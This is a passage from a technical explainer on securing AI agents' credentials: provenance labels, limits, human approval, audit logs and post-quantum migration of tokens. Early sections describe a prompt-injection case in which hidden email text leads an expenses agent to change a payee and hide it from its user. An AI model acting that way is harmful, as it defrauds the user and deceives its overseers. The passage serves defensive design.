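A company can't write a rule for every field, but it can restrict where the values come from. To do this, software labels each piece of data with its source and keeps the label as the data moves through the task. The account number would carry the label "outside email", and a general rule would require payees to come from Ana or the company's own records.

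Kurakin and colleagues list two such designs, CaMeL and FIDES, among defences that apply older principles of systems security. CaMeL uses two models. One receives only Ana's request and writes a short program for the task. The other reads the emails and extracts values such as the amount, but can't call any tools. The planted line can therefore corrupt an extracted value, but can't add a step to the program. FIDES labels data by trustworthiness and secrecy, so it can also stop the agent from sending private mail to an outsider.

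Tracking suits tasks whose steps are clear from the start. If Ana writes "do whatever the hotel asks", the agent has to take its next steps from the hotel's email, and a strict rule would block the task. The labels also disappear when data passes through a service that doesn't keep them. If an attacker gets a false account number into the supplier's records and the company trusts those records, the number comes back with a trusted label.

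### Limits on amount and rate

Limits apply even if nobody recognises an attack. The finance service could accept one claim per trip from an agent, hold any payment to a new account for two days, and cap the total that all agents can claim in an hour. The hold would give Ana time to notice that her money hasn't arrived.

The finance service can also detect patterns that no single agent can. If 20 employees' claims name the same account, each claim may look ordinary, but counting the claims per account exposes the fraud. Limits also help protect against accidents, such as the loops that the OpenID Foundation warns can exhaust a company's API credits.

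### What human approval adds

Ana knows things that no company record contains, such as how many nights she stayed, so she can reject an invented night even when every rule permits it. Her approval is probably the best protection against plausible false claims.

Ana's approval helps only if she sees the real claim. The competition required attacks to leave no suspicious signs in the agent's final answer, so a hijacked agent could easily write "Hotel Lisbon, 412 euros" and leave out the payee. The broker should therefore build the approval screen from the claim it is about to send. Few people know their account number by heart, so the screen should also show that this account isn't the one on Ana's payroll record.

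People also get tired of approving things. NIST compares this consent fatigue to "MFA bombing", in which attackers send someone login prompts until they accept one. An agent that asks too often trains its user to click "allow". The OpenID Foundation says approving each action stops working when agents perform hundreds or thousands of actions per session, and AWS adds that this approach shifts liability to people who have little chance of reviewing the actions well.

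None of the three gives a figure for how often people approve an agent's requests without reading them, but the evidence from older permission prompts is discouraging. In a 2012 study of Android phones by Felt and colleagues, only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permissions when they installed it, and 3% of survey respondents could answer all three questions about what permissions meant. Ana may do better with expenses, because a hotel bill is less abstract than a phone permission.

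A company can measure how carefully employees read claims by occasionally inserting a harmless test claim with a wrong payee and counting how many employees approve it. This is a more direct measure than the approval rate, which can be high even when people read carefully. If 99 of 100 claims are correct, a careful reader will approve 99 of them.

### Approving a whole plan in advance

Instead of approving each step, Ana could approve a plan at the start. NIST mentions "flight plans" of this kind as a way to reduce consent fatigue. For the Lisbon trip, the plan could be:

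1. Search mail from 23 to 30 November for receipts.
2. Ask the supplier for one hotel invoice.
3. File one claim of at most 450 euros, payable to Ana's payroll account.

Ana reads the three-line plan before any stranger's text reaches the model. The broker must then make the agent follow it. The OpenID Foundation says the authorization system must enforce all policies that users set in advance, because the agent could ignore them if they were only advice. The changed payee would violate step 3, so the broker would refuse the claim or ask Ana about it.

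A plan can't include facts that nobody knows yet, so a claim with an invented extra night would still fit it. A second approval, just before the claim goes out, would let Ana check the nights, the amount and the payee. With only two prompts per trip, she may actually read both.

AWS wants companies to have people decide on serious actions at first, then relax that requirement as evidence accumulates. Companies would record what the agent proposed, what the person decided and what happened, then switch to checking actions afterwards for the types the agent handles well. If 300 claims contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, but that result covers only ordinary mail. An attacker may wait until nobody reviews the claims any more, so changes of payee should still require approval, however good the agent's record is.

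### Logs that the agent can't alter

After a false payment, the company needs a record that doesn't depend on what the agent reports. AWS compares an agent that can edit its logs to an employee who can edit their own audit trail. The broker should therefore write the log and send it to storage where the agent has no account. Each entry can contain a hash of the one before, so that deleting or changing an entry breaks the chain. An intruder with full control of the storage could recompute the whole chain, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system.

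An entry for the false claim, in a company that had no rule about payees, might look like this:

```
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T09:07:14Z",
  "issuer": "https://login.example.com/",
  "agent": "expenses-agent/7f3a",
  "for": "5ba552d67",
  "token_id": "c81f40e2a7",
  "audience": "https://finance.example.com/",
  "scope": "expenses.submit",
  "valid": "09:00-09:15",
  "action": "submit_claim",
  "amount": "412.00",
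  "payee": "account-8841",
  "sources": ["mail-5521"],
  "approval": "none",
  "policy": "expenses-v12",
  "decision": "allow",
  "previous_hash": "9c2e..."
}
```

The OpenID Foundation asks for logs that record the issuer, the agent, the person behind it, the scope and audience, the validity period, any narrowing of permissions during token exchange, and the final decision. These entries show who authorised the action. The action's details, the policy version and the sources help explain why it happened. If Ana had approved the claim, the log should also include the exact text she saw.

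An investigator would trace the payment to the claim. The token identifier leads to the issuer's log, which shows that Ana logged in at 08:40 and gave the agent permission to file claims. The instance name shows which copy of the agent acted, and the source entry leads to the email with the hidden line. Without that entry, the investigator could trace the claim only to Ana, who did nothing wrong. The log should store the email's identifier instead of its text, because storing the text would create a second copy of everyone's mail that attackers could steal.

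Gaps in monitoring can leave such a record incomplete. The OpenID group found that when an MCP connection switches from ordinary web requests to WebSocket, a protocol for continuous two-way traffic, tools that inspect web requests can no longer monitor the connection. A broker that makes the calls itself doesn't have this problem, as long as the agent can't connect to outside services any other way.

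### Whether permissions can govern conduct

NIST sees established identity practices as the foundation for agent security. The OpenID Foundation agrees, and argues that even a model that perfectly resists prompt injection is unsafe if it has excessive privileges or credentials that nobody can audit. A commenter on NIST's post objected that agents' actions are probabilistic and that "permissions control the reach but not what the agent does".

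The objection is right about the token in Ana's case. The scope `expenses.submit` gave the agent access to the claim form but did not restrict what it entered. But the line between reach and conduct depends on how detailed the permissions are. If the permission names the payee, the agent can't pay anyone else. Such detailed permissions also depend on identity. The policy engine must identify the claim as Ana's to look up her payroll account, and the finance service must be able to recognise agents to set stricter limits for them.

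A company can't refine its permissions to cover facts it doesn't know in advance, such as how many nights Ana stayed at a hotel. To check these facts, the finance service needs evidence from outside the agent, like the hotel's billing record or Ana's memory. A policy engine that judges each call separately also misses harmful combinations of permitted steps. Kurakin and colleagues mention that listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine but together amount to a ransomware attack. The engine therefore needs to consider what the agent has already done during the task.

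## Which agent credentials a break in public-key cryptography would endanger

Every check on Ana's token depends on nobody being able to work out a private key from the matching public key. A large quantum computer could do this for RSA and elliptic-curve keys, which sign nearly all tokens today. Nobody has yet disclosed having such a computer. A mathematical shortcut that ran on ordinary computers would have the same effect.

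### How a quantum computer would find a private key

An RSA public key contains a huge number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. Peter Shor published an algorithm in 1994 that finds them through a repeating pattern. With 21 in place of a real key, it works like this:

1. The attacker picks a number, such as 2, and divides its powers by 21. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 6.
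2. Half the period is 3, and 2³ = 8.
3. The numbers on either side of 8 are 7 and 9. The largest number that divides both 7 and 21 is 7, and the largest that divides both 9 and 21 is 3. These are the two primes.

If a starting number doesn't work, the attacker picks another. For a real key, the period can have hundreds of digits, so an ordinary computer can't find it by listing remainders. A quantum computer can process a vast number of powers in one combined state. The quantum Fourier transform then makes most wrong answers cancel out, and the attacker can calculate the period from the result of a measurement.

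Elliptic-curve keys have a similar weakness. The public key is a point *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a publicly known point and *d* is the private key. The sum *aG* + *bQ* stays the same if *a* increases by *d* and *b* decreases by 1. Shor's algorithm can find this pattern too, which reveals *d*.

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a NIST draft (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), lists RSA and the two common elliptic-curve signature schemes, ECDSA and EdDSA, as vulnerable to Shor's algorithm. The RS256 signature on Ana's token and the ES256 signature on her agent's DPoP proofs are therefore both vulnerable. Message authentication codes made with a hash function (HMACs) lack the pattern that Shor's algorithm exploits, and NIST doesn't expect organisations to replace them.

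### Why hardware and rotation offer little protection

An issuer has to publish its public key so that services can check its tokens. An attacker with a suitable computer could download that key, calculate the private key from it and sign a token for the chief executive, without any intrusion that the issuer could detect. A finance service would find the signature valid. If the service required proof of possession, the attacker could meet that requirement by putting the hash of their own agent key in the token.

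A hardware security module doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker calculates the private key from the public key instead of copying it from the device. Rotation helps only if the calculation takes longer than the period during which services accept the key. If services accept each key for 90 days, an attacker who needs a week to calculate it can forge tokens for the other 83 days, but one who needs 100 days ends up with an expired key. A careful issuer also publishes each new public key some time before signing with the matching private key, which gives the attacker more time to calculate it.

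Published estimates of how many qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) and how much time it would take to break a public key have changed quickly. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million qubits could break a 2048-bit RSA key in eight hours. In 2025, Gidney estimated that fewer than a million qubits could do it in less than a week. In March 2026, Google researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in minutes. The same month, researchers from Caltech and the start-up Oratomic estimated that a machine built from individual atoms could break such a key in a few days with 26,000 qubits. They expected breaking a 2048-bit RSA key to take ten to a hundred times as long.

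These calculations are for machines that nobody has built, and they depend on assumptions about error rates. But the requirements fell mainly because of better algorithms and error correction, so the size of today's machines is a poor guide to how soon one could break public-key cryptography. The Google and Oratomic results led Cloudflare to move its own target for full post-quantum security to 2029, according to *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone* (Goldberg and Voci, 2026).

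If the estimates are right, rotating an RSA signing key every 90 days might protect it from a slow atom-based quantum computer, but not from the machine in Gidney's 2025 estimate. No practical rotation schedule would protect an elliptic-curve signing key from a quantum computer that can break it in minutes, because services may keep using a copy of the issuer's key list for a day.

### Forged tokens and recorded traffic

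Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* describes two risks for identity systems: forged credentials and the later decryption of stored data. These risks require action at different times.

Attackers can't forge tokens until they can break the signature algorithm. If that happens in 2032, Ana's token from December 2026 will have expired years earlier. Forged tokens will work only at services that still accept RSA or elliptic-curve signatures then. A company that has replaced those signatures everywhere by that time won't be harmed by having used them in 2026.

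An attacker could record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it with a future quantum computer, an approach known as "harvest now, decrypt later". When Ana's agent connects to another service, the two sides often agree on an encryption key through an elliptic-curve exchange, and a powerful enough quantum computer could calculate that key from the recording. Access tokens in the recording will have expired, but an API key still works if nobody has replaced it, and a refresh token without an expiry date may work too. DPoP won't protect an old refresh token, because the recording also contains the agent's public key, from which the attacker can calculate the private one. The recording would also reveal Ana's mail, including any passwords in it.

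The company can start protecting these connections now with a hybrid key exchange. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a memorandum from the White House budget office, explains how it works in TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol. The two sides run a conventional exchange and a post-quantum one, then derive the encryption key from both results, so an eavesdropper has to break both to read the conversation.

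Goldberg and Voci report that post-quantum encryption protects over two-thirds of browser traffic to Cloudflare's network. But Ana's agent isn't a browser and uses whatever TLS library its developers chose. The service it connects to must also support the same post-quantum method, so the company needs to test the agent's connections separately. Any proxy that ends one TLS connection and starts another must support post-quantum encryption on both connections.

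### Ana's credentials after a break

| Credential | What a break would allow | When it would matter | Urgency of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer's signing key | Forging tokens for any employee or agent | From the break until services reject the old algorithm | High, because every service must first learn to check new signatures |
| Certificate root | Issuing certificates for a false agent or a false finance service | From the break until every machine stops trusting the root | Highest, because roots last for years and many devices store them |
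| Agent key | Using a copied token, or posing as the agent if its key is on record at the issuer | From the break, while the token or the registration is valid | Low for a key that lasts an hour, high for a registered key |
| Access token | Nothing new, apart from forgery with the signing key | A recorded copy expires long before the break | Low, once the signing key has changed |
| Refresh token or API key | Reading it in recorded traffic and using it | From the break if it still works, even if someone recorded it today | High: protect connections now and replace old keys |
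| Encrypted token | Reading its claims, if the issuer encrypted it with a public-key method | From the break, including for copies recorded today | High if the claims will stay sensitive for years |
| HMAC-signed token | Nothing directly | Only if the shared secret crossed a recorded connection and is still in use | Low |
| Signed audit log | Replacing it with a false log that has a valid signature | From the break, for as long as anyone needs the log as evidence | Medium: protect old entries before the break |

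The certificate root comes first because it is the slowest to replace. The expenses agent's certificate lasts an hour, but every machine that checks it has to store the root behind it, often for ten years or more. An attacker who calculated the root's private key could issue a certificate in the agent's name. If they could also redirect traffic, they could pose as the finance service and collect the tokens that agents send to it. The chips and cloud documents that prove which machine an agent runs on often rely on vulnerable signatures too, so an attacker might be able to fake this attestation.

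Replacing agents' keys before the issuer's would achieve little, because an attacker can forge tokens without the agents' keys. The exception is when an agent authenticates to the issuer with a key it registered years ago, since an attacker who calculated the private key could request genuine tokens even after the issuer had moved to post-quantum signatures.

A break in public-key cryptography would not endanger HMAC-signed tokens or macaroons, which also use HMACs. It would endanger Biscuit tokens in their current form, because they use elliptic-curve signatures. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, NIST believes that its approved symmetric methods with at least 128 bits of classical security meet at least the lowest of its five post-quantum security categories. Switching every token to an HMAC would be a poor solution, because the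 receiving services could then forge tokens. Vought tells US agencies to avoid protocols based on symmetric keys.

The company can protect the audit log by signing its latest hash with a post-quantum signature before the break. That one signature protects all the earlier entries, because Shor's algorithm doesn't break the hashes that link them. Payment mandates also need protection before the break. If Ana disputes a hotel booking years later, her elliptic-curve signature will prove little unless the merchant can show that it existed before anyone could forge it.

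### Official deadlines

| Systems | Dates |
|---|---|
| US federal agencies' most important systems | Post-quantum key establishment by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 |
| Other US federal systems | 2035 |
| US national security systems | New commercial systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and older ones that can't run them go out of use by 2030 |
| United Kingdom | Plans by 2028, high-priority systems by 2031, everything by 2035 |
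| European Union | First steps by the end of 2026, high-risk uses by the end of 2030, medium-risk uses and as many low-risk uses as feasible by the end of 2035 |

The first row comes from the White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (June 2026). It covers high-impact systems and "high value assets", but not national security systems. Vought's memorandum adds the 2035 date for the remaining systems and gives priority to access control systems that use vulnerable public-key algorithms, which probably include many token issuers.

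Private companies don't have to meet these dates unless they sell to the government. The order calls for a proposed rule by 19 December 2026 that would require certain contractors to follow NIST's cryptographic standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. If the rule passes in that form, some contractors may have to replace their signatures a year before the agencies they supply do.

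*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), finalised in October from a 2024 draft, sets out NIST's plan for phasing out vulnerable public-key algorithms. According to MeriTalk, NIST will deprecate them after 2030, meaning organisations may still use them but must accept some risk. It will disallow them after 2035. NIST has since said it will publish a faster timetable, but Biometric Update reports that it has given no new dates.

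The NSA's Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0) specifies which algorithms to use in national security systems. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* gives the 2027 and 2030 dates, which come from a related government policy. The UK dates are recommendations from its National Cyber Security Centre, and the EU dates come from a roadmap that member states agreed in June 2025.

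The US order schedules the replacement of encryption a year before that of signatures, which makes sense because attackers can already record traffic to decrypt later. But signatures may take longer to replace. NIST says similar changes have taken 10 to 20 years from the first standard to full use. At that pace, the post-quantum standards of August 2024 would be in full use between 2034 and 2044. Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms* therefore argues that organisations should start with ML-DSA, the best all-round signature scheme among the current standards, even though better ones are in development.

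### The December 2026 announcements

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, the mathematics behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards. An internal Claude model had discovered a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems much faster once they are large enough. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, an independent panel of 21 cryptographers, found that an attack using the algorithm would need more computing resources than known attacks at the sizes in NIST's standards. Biometric Update reports that NIST reviewed the research and reaffirmed its confidence in the standards.

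Two days later, the NSA urged owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, citing discoveries by AI companies and progress in quantum computing. According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had just published. The NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography.

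The NSA's advisory covers identity credentials as well as encryption. According to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*, the agency advises organisations to first inventory where they use cryptography, then move servers to TLS 1.3, set up post-quantum certificate authorities and roots, reissue certificates and re-sign software. They should isolate and monitor any system they can't upgrade. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* adds that the agency prioritises firmware signatures and the keys built into hardware, because owners may be unable to change these after purchase.

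On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and have no connection to Anthropic's lattice papers. They are withholding their methods. Both now plan to migrate their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, with critical systems finishing sooner.

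Neither the companies nor the US agencies named an algorithm. Their advice doesn't reveal one either, because the post-quantum standards replace both key exchange and signatures, so the announcements aren't evidence that anyone can forge Ana's tokens.

They are still a reason for her company to find out how fast it could change algorithms. Attackers need years to build a quantum computer, but they could use a weakness that works on ordinary computers as soon as they learned of it. The finance service accepts only RS256, so if the issuer switched to another algorithm in an emergency, the service would reject every new token until someone changed that setting.

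## Moving agent credentials to post-quantum signatures

Ana's company has to choose a replacement for RS256 before it can change the setting that limits the finance service to that algorithm. NIST (2024) released standards for two post-quantum signature schemes, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, in August 2024. It is still working on a standard for a third, FN-DSA.

### ML-DSA, SLH-DSA and FN-DSA

The table uses Cloudflare's figures from June 2026. Times are relative to ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of ML-DSA.

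| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Signature in a JWT (characters) | Time to sign | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 (elliptic curve) | 32 | 64 | 86 | 0.15 | 1.3 |
| RSA-2048, as in RS256 | 272 | 256 | 342 | 80 | 0.4 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 3,227 | 1 | 1 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | 10,475 | 14,000 | 40 |
| FN-DSA-512 | 897 | 666 | 888 | 3 | 0.7 |

A JWT encodes every three bytes as four characters, so signatures grow by a third. ES256 signatures are the same size as Ed25519 ones. The stronger ML-DSA-65 and ML-DSA-87 produce signatures of 3,309 and 4,627 bytes, which take up 4,412 and 6,170 characters in a JWT.

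The difficulty with ML-DSA is size, which comes from how the scheme works. But an issuer that moves from RS256 to ML-DSA-44 needs only about 1/80 of the processor time to sign each token.

An ML-DSA public key consists of a grid of numbers, *A*, and a list *t* = *As*₁ + *s*₂, with all arithmetic modulo a fixed prime. The private key is the two lists *s*₁ and *s*₂, which contain only small numbers. Without *s*₂, anyone could find *s*₁ with ordinary algebra. With it, no known method is practical at the standard's sizes. The issuer signs a token like this:

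1. It picks a random list *y* and calculates *Ay*.
2. It hashes the token's text together with a rounded version of *Ay*, which gives a challenge *c*.
3. It calculates *z* = *y* + *cs*₁.
4. If the result could reveal something about the private key, it throws *z* away and starts again.

The signature consists of *c*, *z* and a short hint. The finance service calculates *Az* − *ct*, which equals *Ay* − *cs*₂. Because *cs*₂ is small, this is close to *Ay*, and the hint corrects the rounding. The service then checks that the hash gives *c* again. Under NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (FIPS 204), *z* in ML-DSA-44 has 1,024 numbers of 18 bits each, which take up 2,304 of the signature's 2,420 bytes.

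Step 4 makes signing times vary. IETF's *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026) notes that the first signing attempt doesn't always succeed and that ML-DSA-44 needs about four attempts on average.

SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, so a better attack on the lattice problems behind ML-DSA wouldn't affect it. But if an ML-DSA-44 signature took a tenth of a millisecond, an SLH-DSA-128s signature would take 1.4 seconds. At that speed, an issuer signing three tokens a second would keep more than four processor cores busy. SLH-DSA is therefore much better suited to a certificate root, which signs rarely and has to last for years, than to tokens.

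In theory, FN-DSA looks best for tokens. It also uses lattices, but signs by finding a lattice point close to a target derived from the message. Perlner's *FIPS 206 Status Update* lists floating-point arithmetic among FN-DSA's special challenges. Cloudflare warns that developers find it hard to make signing both fast and safe from attackers who measure how long it takes. An issuer that signs thousands of tokens an hour at strangers' request gives such attackers many signing times to measure.

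NIST is also considering schemes with smaller signatures. One of them, UOV, has a 96-byte signature but a public key of about 66 kilobytes. That could work for an issuer, since services download its key once and use it to check many tokens. It would be impractical for DPoP proofs, which carry the key every time. According to *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Cryptography Candidates to Next Round of Standardization* (Smith, 2026), the current round of review will take about two years, so Ana's company can't wait for these schemes.

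### Algorithm names for JWTs

A token's header has to identify its signature algorithm by a name that every service recognizes. The IETF's JOSE standards, which include the JWT signature format, define these names.

| Scheme | Names | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA | ML-DSA-44, ML-DSA-65, ML-DSA-87 | Standard since May 2026 |
| SLH-DSA | SLH-DSA-SHA2-128s, SLH-DSA-SHAKE-128s | Draft |
| FN-DSA | FN-DSA-512, FN-DSA-1024 | Draft that depends on an unfinished NIST standard |
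| ML-DSA with an elliptic-curve signature | Six combinations, such as ML-DSA-44-Ed25519 | Draft |

*ML-DSA for JSON Object Signing and Encryption (JOSE)* (Prorock and Steele, 2026) defines the ML-DSA names. In *ML-DSA algorithm identifiers assigned*, Jones (2025) told developers in April 2025 that they could start using the names before the standard was finished.

Prorock and Steele also define a new key type, AKP (Algorithm Key Pair). In the issuer's published list, a new signing key might look like this:

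```
{
  "kid": "key-2027-06",
  "kty": "AKP",
  "alg": "ML-DSA-44",
  "pub": "..."
}
```

Every AKP key must name its algorithm. This entry is optional for older key types, which helped enable the attack in which a service uses an RSA public key as a shared secret. The private key is always a 32-byte seed from which software can calculate the full key, so the issuer has little to store but must guard the seed as carefully as the key itself.

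In *SLH-DSA for JOSE and COSE*, Prorock, Steele and Tschofenig (2026) propose names for only two of the twelve SLH-DSA versions in NIST's standard. They don't expect every general-purpose JWT library to support them, and they mention firmware signing as the main use. The IETF draft for FN-DSA gives late 2026 or early 2027 as the expected date for NIST's FN-DSA standard, which may be optimistic. In 2025, Perlner described a public draft of the standard as basically written, but wolfSSL's *wolfCrypt Now Supports Native Falcon anticipating FN-DSA Standardization* later reported that NIST still hadn't published it.

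### Support in products

*Post-Quantum Signatures for JOSE and COSE* (2026), a post on the blog Musings on Digital Identity, divides the move into four steps: develop the algorithms, standardise their use, update software and deploy it. The ML-DSA standard completed the second step for JWTs in May. The blog's author, Michael Jones, co-chaired the IETF group that produced the standard.

Support for post-quantum signatures is arriving unevenly. Yubico has built prototype security keys that sign with ML-DSA, and the FIDO2 requirements for login servers now recommend ML-DSA. Biometric Update reports that authID's biometric authorization platform will support ML-DSA-65 and two versions of SLH-DSA. These products mostly help people log in, and they don't sign the access tokens that agents use.

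The issuer's hardware is further along in supporting post-quantum signatures. Amazon's and Google's cloud key services began offering ML-DSA signing in 2025, and makers of hardware security modules have added it through firmware updates. A company that needs a certified module has to check that the certificate covers the new firmware.

In 2025, SPIRE could create only RSA and elliptic-curve signing keys, and the SPIFFE rules for JWTs allowed no other types. Ana's company should check the current release before it plans to move its agents' certificates. If SPIRE still doesn't support post-quantum signatures, the company can move its access tokens first, because the OAuth issuer signs those with a separate key.

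### What fits in an 8 KB header

Agents normally send tokens in web request headers, and servers limit the size of these. By default, Tomcat, a common Java web server, accepts 8,192 bytes for all headers together, while the Apache and nginx web servers allow about that much for each header.

Ana's finance token has 282 bytes of claims once extra spaces are removed and the hash of the agent's key is added. The claims take up 376 characters when encoded, and a header naming ML-DSA-44 takes up 72. With the 3,227-character signature and the two periods that separate the parts, the token has 72 + 376 + 3,227 + 2 = 3,677 characters.

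The DPoP proof, which the agent signs anew for every request, is larger because it contains the agent's public key. The key is 1,312 bytes long, or 1,750 characters when encoded. It is then encoded again as part of the proof's header, so it takes up about 2,333 of the proof's 5,885 characters.

The last column below adds a delegation chain of three separately signed tokens, with one proof from the current sender. It assumes that each token is as long as Ana's and that the service can look up the signers' keys.

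| All signatures made with | Token | DPoP proof | Both | Three-link chain and proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES256 | 531 | 520 | 1,051 | 2,113 |
| FN-DSA-512 | 1,340 | 2,810 | 4,150 | 6,830 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 3,677 | 5,885 | 9,562 | 16,916 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 4,862 | 8,208 | 13,070 | 22,794 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 10,936 | 10,879 | 21,815 | 43,687 |

With ML-DSA-44, Ana's token and proof would fit within the limits of a server that caps the size of each header separately, but not one that caps their total size. With ML-DSA-65, the proof alone exceeds 8,192 characters by 16. A server usually rejects a request with oversized headers before it reaches the application, so the finance service's own log may not record the failure.

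Token exchange avoids most of the growth along a chain. Its nested "act" claims list earlier agents inside one token with one signature, so two actors add only about 80 characters. Formats that keep a signature for every link, such as Biscuit and several of the 2026 proposals, give better evidence of who delegated what, but post-quantum signatures make their tokens grow much more with each link.

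### Making requests smaller

The easiest remedy is to leave the agent's DPoP key on ES256 for now. A token signed with ML-DSA-44 and a proof signed with ES256 together take 4,197 characters. An attacker who later broke the agent's key would still need an unexpired token, so the token's short lifetime limits the risk. This only postpones the problem, but the company may have better options by the time it has to change the agents' keys.

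The company can also easily raise the header limit on its own servers, though this uses some memory and every proxy along the way needs the same change. It can't make that change on the supplier's systems.

The issuer can give the agent a **reference token**, a random string of 43 characters, and keep the claims itself. A request with this token and an ML-DSA-44 proof has 5,928 characters. As with introspection, the finance service depends on the issuer at every call. Its connection to the issuer also needs post-quantum protection, because the service trusts any answer it receives over that connection.

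Moving the token into the request body avoids header size limits. OAuth permits this for some requests with form data but discourages it, and many read requests have no body. DPoP and the Model Context Protocol both put the token in a header, so the client and server would need their own arrangement for sending it in the body. Gateways that check tokens would also have to read the body of every request.

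An agent could instead send **one proof per session**, roughly as mutual TLS already does. With ML-DSA-44, a client certificate's public key and signature, plus the signature that proves possession of the private key, take 6,152 bytes per connection, not counting any intermediate certificates. If the expenses agent opens 300 emails over one connection, it saves about 1.8 megabytes of DPoP proofs. But the mail service has to keep track of which connection or session belongs to which agent, and a session identifier that isn't tied to a key is a bearer token. An MCP server can't use the protocol's own sessions for this, because the July 2026 revision removed them.

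Prorock and Steele suggest the smaller change of sending a thumbprint (a hash of the key) where a protocol would otherwise repeat the whole key. If the finance service already had the agent's key, a proof with only the thumbprint would need 3,559 characters, and the token and proof together would come to 7,236, which barely fits. However, DPoP currently requires the full key in every proof, so this change would require a new version of the standard.

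Within one trust domain, the company could use **symmetric keys**. A gateway would check the agent's post-quantum token once, then issue an internal token with a 43-character message authentication code. The gateway needs a separate secret for each internal program so that one program can't forge tokens for another. Twenty secrets for twenty programs is manageable, but across companies the number of secrets and the trust they require grow quickly.

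For Ana's company, ML-DSA-44 tokens with ES256 proofs are probably the best first stage, with mutual TLS for busy internal connections. However, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) advises adopters to choose the highest security level each application can support, which favors ML-DSA-87 where it fits. An ML-DSA-87 token and an ES256 proof do fit together, at 7,140 characters, but they leave only about a kilobyte for cookies and everything else. The choice is easier for a certificate root, which can use ML-DSA-87 or SLH-DSA because the other side normally has it stored already.

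### Hybrid signatures

A hybrid signature combines a post-quantum scheme with a conventional one, so a forger has to break both. Prabel, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PQ/T Hybrid Composite Signatures for JOSE and COSE*, define six combinations of ML-DSA with an elliptic-curve signature. The issuer would sign Ana's token as follows:

1. It hashes the token's text and adds a fixed prefix and a label that names the combination.
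2. It signs the result with its ML-DSA key and again with its elliptic-curve key.
3. It joins the two signatures and puts them in the token as one.

The finance service must reject the token if either signature fails verification. The label prevents an attacker from extracting the ML-DSA signature and presenting it as a standalone one. For the same reason, the issuer may not use either key anywhere else.

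In January 2026, the IETF's JOSE group debated hybrid signatures, which combine elliptic-curve signatures with ML-DSA, in an email thread that includes a reply from Prabel (2026). Michael Jones supported the design because nobody knows whether elliptic curves or ML-DSA will be broken first. Simo Sorce of Red Hat objected that JWT signatures mostly serve online logins. He wrote that no one will break conventional signatures so suddenly that issuers won't have time to change keys. With hybrids, every service has the burden of supporting two schemes and can't just drop one after it is broken. Others pointed to signatures that have to last, such as those on firmware, software records and the trust anchors of federations. Prabel added that hybrids could help companies that can't upgrade all their software at once.

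Prabel's last argument is weak, because a service that supports only RS256 can't check a hybrid signature either. Sorce's point about size also matters less than it seems, since adding Ed25519 to ML-DSA-44 lengthens the token by only 96 characters. Sorce's main point holds for a token that lasts fifteen minutes, provided the company can change algorithms quickly. If the change would take weeks, a hybrid signature protects the company in the meantime against a sudden break of ML-DSA.

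Once someone has a large quantum computer, the elliptic-curve half adds no protection, so a later break of ML-DSA would be enough to forge tokens. Combining ML-DSA with SLH-DSA would protect against this but produce signatures of nearly 14,000 characters. The group adopted the proposal, and Prabel and colleagues published a third revision in July, but it is still a draft. Ana's company shouldn't wait for it before moving to ML-DSA.

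### The order of migration

An issuer that changes first breaks every service that can't yet check its tokens. Biometric Update makes the related point that new signatures bring limited benefit until the services that rely on them can verify them. The company should therefore prepare the services before the issuer:

1. **Inventory.** List every program that signs or checks a token, the algorithms and libraries it uses, its header limit and the person who can change it. Include suppliers, gateways and the certificate roots stored on each machine.
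2. **Key exchange in TLS.** Turn on hybrid key exchange for the agents' connections. This protects recorded traffic and doesn't require new tokens or certificates.
3. **Receiving services.** Update them to accept ML-DSA-44 as well as RS256, and test them with full-size requests. Install the new certificate root on every machine as well, long before any certificate depends on it.
4. **Issuers.** Publish the ML-DSA public key, then start signing with it.
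5. **Agent keys.** Replace keys that agents registered years ago before those that last an hour.
6. **Removal.** Stop accepting RS256, take the old public key off the list and destroy the private key.

The issuer can switch one audience at a time because each of its access tokens has only one. For example, it can start signing with ML-DSA for the finance service in March and keep RS256 for the mail service until June. If the finance service starts rejecting tokens, the company can go back to RS256 for that audience alone.

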